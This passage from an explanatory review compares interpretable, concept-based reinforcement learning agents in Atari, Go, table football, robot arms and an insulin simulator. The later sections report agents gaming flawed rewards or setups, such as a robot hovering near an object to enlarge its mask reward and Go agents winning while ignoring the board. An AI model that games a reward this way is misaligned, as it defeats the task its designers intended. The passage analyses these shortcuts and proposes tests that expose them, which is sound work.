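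With deliberately damaged masks that were only 25 percent accurate, CDE still succeeded at least 70 percent of the time in every task. A version that received the same masks as part of its input fell to 30 percent on the light switch. CDE copes with bad masks because its policy works mainly from the camera image and uses a mask only to choose between two internal codes, depending on whether the mask contains enough pixels to count the object as visible. After training, the network predicts this mask itself. A person who corrected a mask during play could therefore change the choice of code but little else, and removing an object from the list would not stop the policy from seeing it in the image. A SCoBot chooses its actions entirely from its concepts, so a person can repair it by changing them, but errors in the concepts also carry through fully to its actions.

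Mao and colleagues also tried the cube-lifting policy on a real robot arm without further training, and it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. Lifting was also the task with by far the best masks. Mao and colleagues report no real-arm results for other methods.

### Discovered concepts in Go

Another option is to let an algorithm find the concepts. *Prism* does this for Go on a small board of 7 by 7 points. The method works in three steps:

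1. An ordinary agent learns to play. Its network turns each board position into 128 numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the positions into 64 groups with similar numbers. Each group counts as one concept.
3. A new policy learns to play with only the group's number as its input.

The new policy chooses in the same way in all positions in a group, which makes the bottleneck very tight. It still won 99.1 percent of its games, about the same as the original agent. The opponent was GnuGo, whose difficulty settings made no difference on such a small board. A player that moves at random beat GnuGo 3.5 percent of the time.

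The groups are numbered but not named, so removal tests are needed to show which ones matter. Removing one group cut the agent's wins by almost half, though that group came up in only 15.4 percent of positions. The most common group came up in 33 percent, but the agent still won 90.6 percent of its games without it. How often an agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to the concept's importance. The paper also reports that removing three of the groups raised the win rate, which can't be right if the agent won every game to begin with.

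A removal test measures how much bad moves hurt the agent in a group of positions, not what the group means. In Pong, random moves would do little harm while the ball is flying away but a lot just before it arrives. The test would therefore identify "ball about to arrive" as the critical concept without showing whether the agent was following the ball or the opponent.

To learn what the most important group represents, someone would have to search its positions for a common feature, and might have to start over after the next clustering. Running the algorithm three times from different starting points gave groups that agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.214 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure, which gives less weight to disagreements about positions near the border between groups, gave 0.587.

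The same method failed in Breakout. The original PPO agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the version with 64 concepts earned 0.3, the same as random play. The paper's explanation is that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the concepts don't capture. The number of concepts may not be the main problem. A person could define 64 concepts by dividing the horizontal gap between ball and paddle into 32 steps of 10 pixels and combining each step with two directions of flight, and these should be enough to play reasonably well. The clustering algorithm instead groups positions that the network represents in a similar way, and two such positions can require opposite moves. Concepts that people choose have a clear advantage in a game like this.

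### The cost of more objects

On average, guided SCoBots trained faster than pixel agents, while unguided SCoBots, which used the full lists of concepts, trained more slowly. These training times don't include the hours people spent shortening the lists. Unguided SCoBots trained faster than pixel agents only in games with few objects, such as Pong, Boxing and Tennis.

The number of relations grows with the square of the number of objects. The table compares the basic set of concepts from the Pong example (2n² + 4n for n objects) with a list of positions and velocities relative to one chosen object (4n).

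| Scene | Objects | Concepts with all pairs | Relative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| table football, 22 figures and a ball | 23 | 1,150 | 92 |
| a cluttered room | 50 | 5,200 | 200 |

Long concept lists also make more work for the person who prunes them. In table football, 814 of the 1,150 concepts would involve at least one of the opponent's eleven figures, whereas in Pong 14 of the 30 concepts involve the opponent.

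If a SCoBot listed only the player and its five nearest neighbours, it would have 96 concepts no matter how many objects there are. The agent would have no information about objects farther away, which is harmless in a crowded room but could be fatal in a game with fast projectiles.

Object-centric world models have a similar problem because they also compare every object with every other. The computation in ObjectZero and COMET grows with the square of the number of objects, which both papers list among their main limitations.

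Some tasks also need far more training than Atari games. Derstroff and colleagues trained their table football agents for about 6.6 billion steps, in 4,096 simulated games at once. The unguided SCoBots processed about 450 frames per second on average, so 6.6 billion steps would take them about 170 days, even if each step were only one frame. Most of this slowness is a software problem, and Delfosse and colleagues expect to save a lot of time by calculating the concepts on a graphics processor.

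Extracting objects from images is harder to speed up. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a training run of 300,000 steps took about 4 hours with masks from the simulator and about 8 hours with masks from the vision model, so the vision model added roughly 0.05 seconds per step. Over 6.6 billion steps, the added time would be about ten years on one graphics processor, although many processors could share the work. CDE no longer needs the vision model after training, but a SCoBot would need its detector for as long as it operated. On a robot, the detector would also have to keep up with the robot's movements.

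### What a person can read

The Darmstadt group's strongest result outside Atari is in table football. Each agent slides and turns four rods, which gives it eight continuous controls. The agents learned the full game by playing against themselves and other opponents. Derstroff and colleagues then matched every training run of one method against every run of another. Of the 50,000 goals in each pairing of methods, a transformer that measured positions relative to the ball conceded 330 to a simpler network and 73 to a transformer that used absolute coordinates.

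A person can read this agent's input, a list of positions and velocities, but not the transformer that chooses its moves, which nobody has turned into rules. The score is therefore evidence that a good list of objects can help in a fast, continuous task, but not that people could find a shortcut in one. The agents also played only in simulation, with perfect position data, and were tested against other agents from the same study. An agent that relied on some habit of those opponents could have won just as clearly.

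Raman and colleagues come closer to a readable agent in their insulin task. They tested it in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, although they refer to "real-world healthcare environments" in their abstract. Every five simulated minutes, the agent chooses a dose based on six quantities, including current blood sugar, its recent trend, the carbohydrates eaten and the insulin still active in the body. The concepts are thresholds on these quantities, and a doctor could understand each one, but the policy that combines them is a neural network.

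A network of this kind can still be readable if it has few inputs. When all the concepts are exact yes-or-no answers, the policy only assigns a response to each combination of answers, so a person could write it out as a table with at most 2ᵏ rows for k concepts. Raman and colleagues let their algorithm select a quarter of the available concepts, which gives the following sizes.

| Task | Available concepts | Selected | Possible combinations |
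|---|---|---|---|
| balancing a pole | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| grid world with a key and a door | 44 | 11 | 2,048 |
| Pong | 228 | 57 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Anyone could check the pole-balancing policy in a minute. The grid world policy might also be manageable, because many combinations of concept values never occur (a pole, for example, can't lean far left and far right at the same time). The Pong policy can't be checked without a further step, such as copying it into a decision tree. Using fewer concepts also makes agents play worse. In the pole task, agents with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100, while agents with three scored 77, even with concept values that were only 95 percent accurate.

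Raman and colleagues report how well the insulin policy controls blood sugar, which is a fair way to evaluate the selected concepts but doesn't reveal shortcuts. Carbohydrates eaten are an early sign that blood sugar will rise, so an agent that always gets correct meal reports might learn to rely on them and pay little attention to blood sugar itself. Real patients forget to report meals, so a tester could hide some meals from the agent, much as HackAtari hides the opponent in Pong, and check whether the agent still responds when blood sugar rises.

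COMET and STICA offer a different kind of explanation. For each object k, their networks calculate a score α_k between 0 and 1 that is supposed to show how relevant the object is to the decision. The score changes the attention weights, which determine how much information a transformer takes from each input. The network multiplies the decision's attention to object k by α_k, and the attention between objects i and j by

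α_i α_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j)

Suppose an agent of this kind played Pong and gave the ball a score of 0.9, the opponent's paddle 0.8 and the displayed points 0.1. The factor would be 0.74 between the ball and the paddle and 0.18 between the ball and the points, so information about the points would have little effect on the agent's move.

Both teams use the word "causal" loosely to describe their methods. Vakhitov and colleagues write that the COMET scores are learned relevance weights and don't identify causes. An agent trained on ordinary Pong would probably give the opponent's paddle a high score, because its position is useful there. That score could mislead a viewer, as importance maps did with the Pong agents, because any sensible player might also watch the paddle.

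A low score would not prove that the agent ignores an object either. In COMET, another transformer mixes information from all the objects before the scores apply, so the ball's code may already contain the position of the opponent's paddle. The same leakage affects concepts estimated by neural networks. The scores might still help in choosing which objects to test first.

### Shortcuts in robot tasks and Go

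One method that Mao and colleagues compared with CDE gave the robot an extra reward in proportion to the number of pixels in the object's mask. The camera was on the robot's wrist, so the robot could enlarge the mask by moving closer, and it learned to hover near the object instead of using it. The reward was wrong, like the one that taught the skier to stop between two flags. The researchers noticed the problem on a map of where the robot's hand had spent its time, and the masks did not help them find it.

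*Prism* contains a better example of a concept layer exposing a strategy that ignores the board position. One of its three Go agents learned by imitating GnuGo, and the version with 64 concepts won 98 percent of its games. In those games, the agent assigned every position to the same concept. The policy's only input was the concept's number, so it received no information about the board. Because it could only play legal moves, it presumably worked through a fixed list of points and skipped the illegal ones.

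The paper reports a similar result from copying a policy from one agent to another by matching their concepts. Careful one-to-one matching gave a win rate of 68.8 percent. A cruder method matched all 64 concepts to a single one, so the agent again could not respond to the board, but its win rate was 97.2 percent, the highest of the five agents compared.

The concept layer made both cases easy to recognise because readers could count the concepts the agent used. They could not have done this with an ordinary network that had the same win rate. The fault lies with GnuGo on a small board, which apparently loses to a player that ignores it, and a stronger opponent would be the obvious repair. Counting the concepts was enough to find the problem without naming them, but this was an extreme case. If an agent had used ten concepts and relied on a misleading one, the count would have looked normal.

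The robot benchmarks may also contain shortcuts. In the block-lifting task that Vakhitov and colleagues used for COMET, the robot starts in a random pose but the block is always in the same place. An agent could learn to move its hand to that place, close it and lift without using the block's position, a shortcut similar to the one in CoinRun. In the pushing task, the target is always the same distance from the cube's starting position, so an agent could push the cube that distance and ignore the target marker.

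The reported scores don't show whether the agents went to a memorised place or looked for the block, but this would be easy to check in a readable agent. If its rules compared the hand's position with fixed numbers, such as "move left if the hand is at x > 0.12", the agent would probably be going to a memorised place, whereas if they used the distance from hand to block, it would be looking for the block. A tester could then move the block 10 centimetres to the side and see where the hand goes. The same test would work for any of the unreadable agents in these studies and would take very little effort, since it only requires changing one object's starting position in the simulator.
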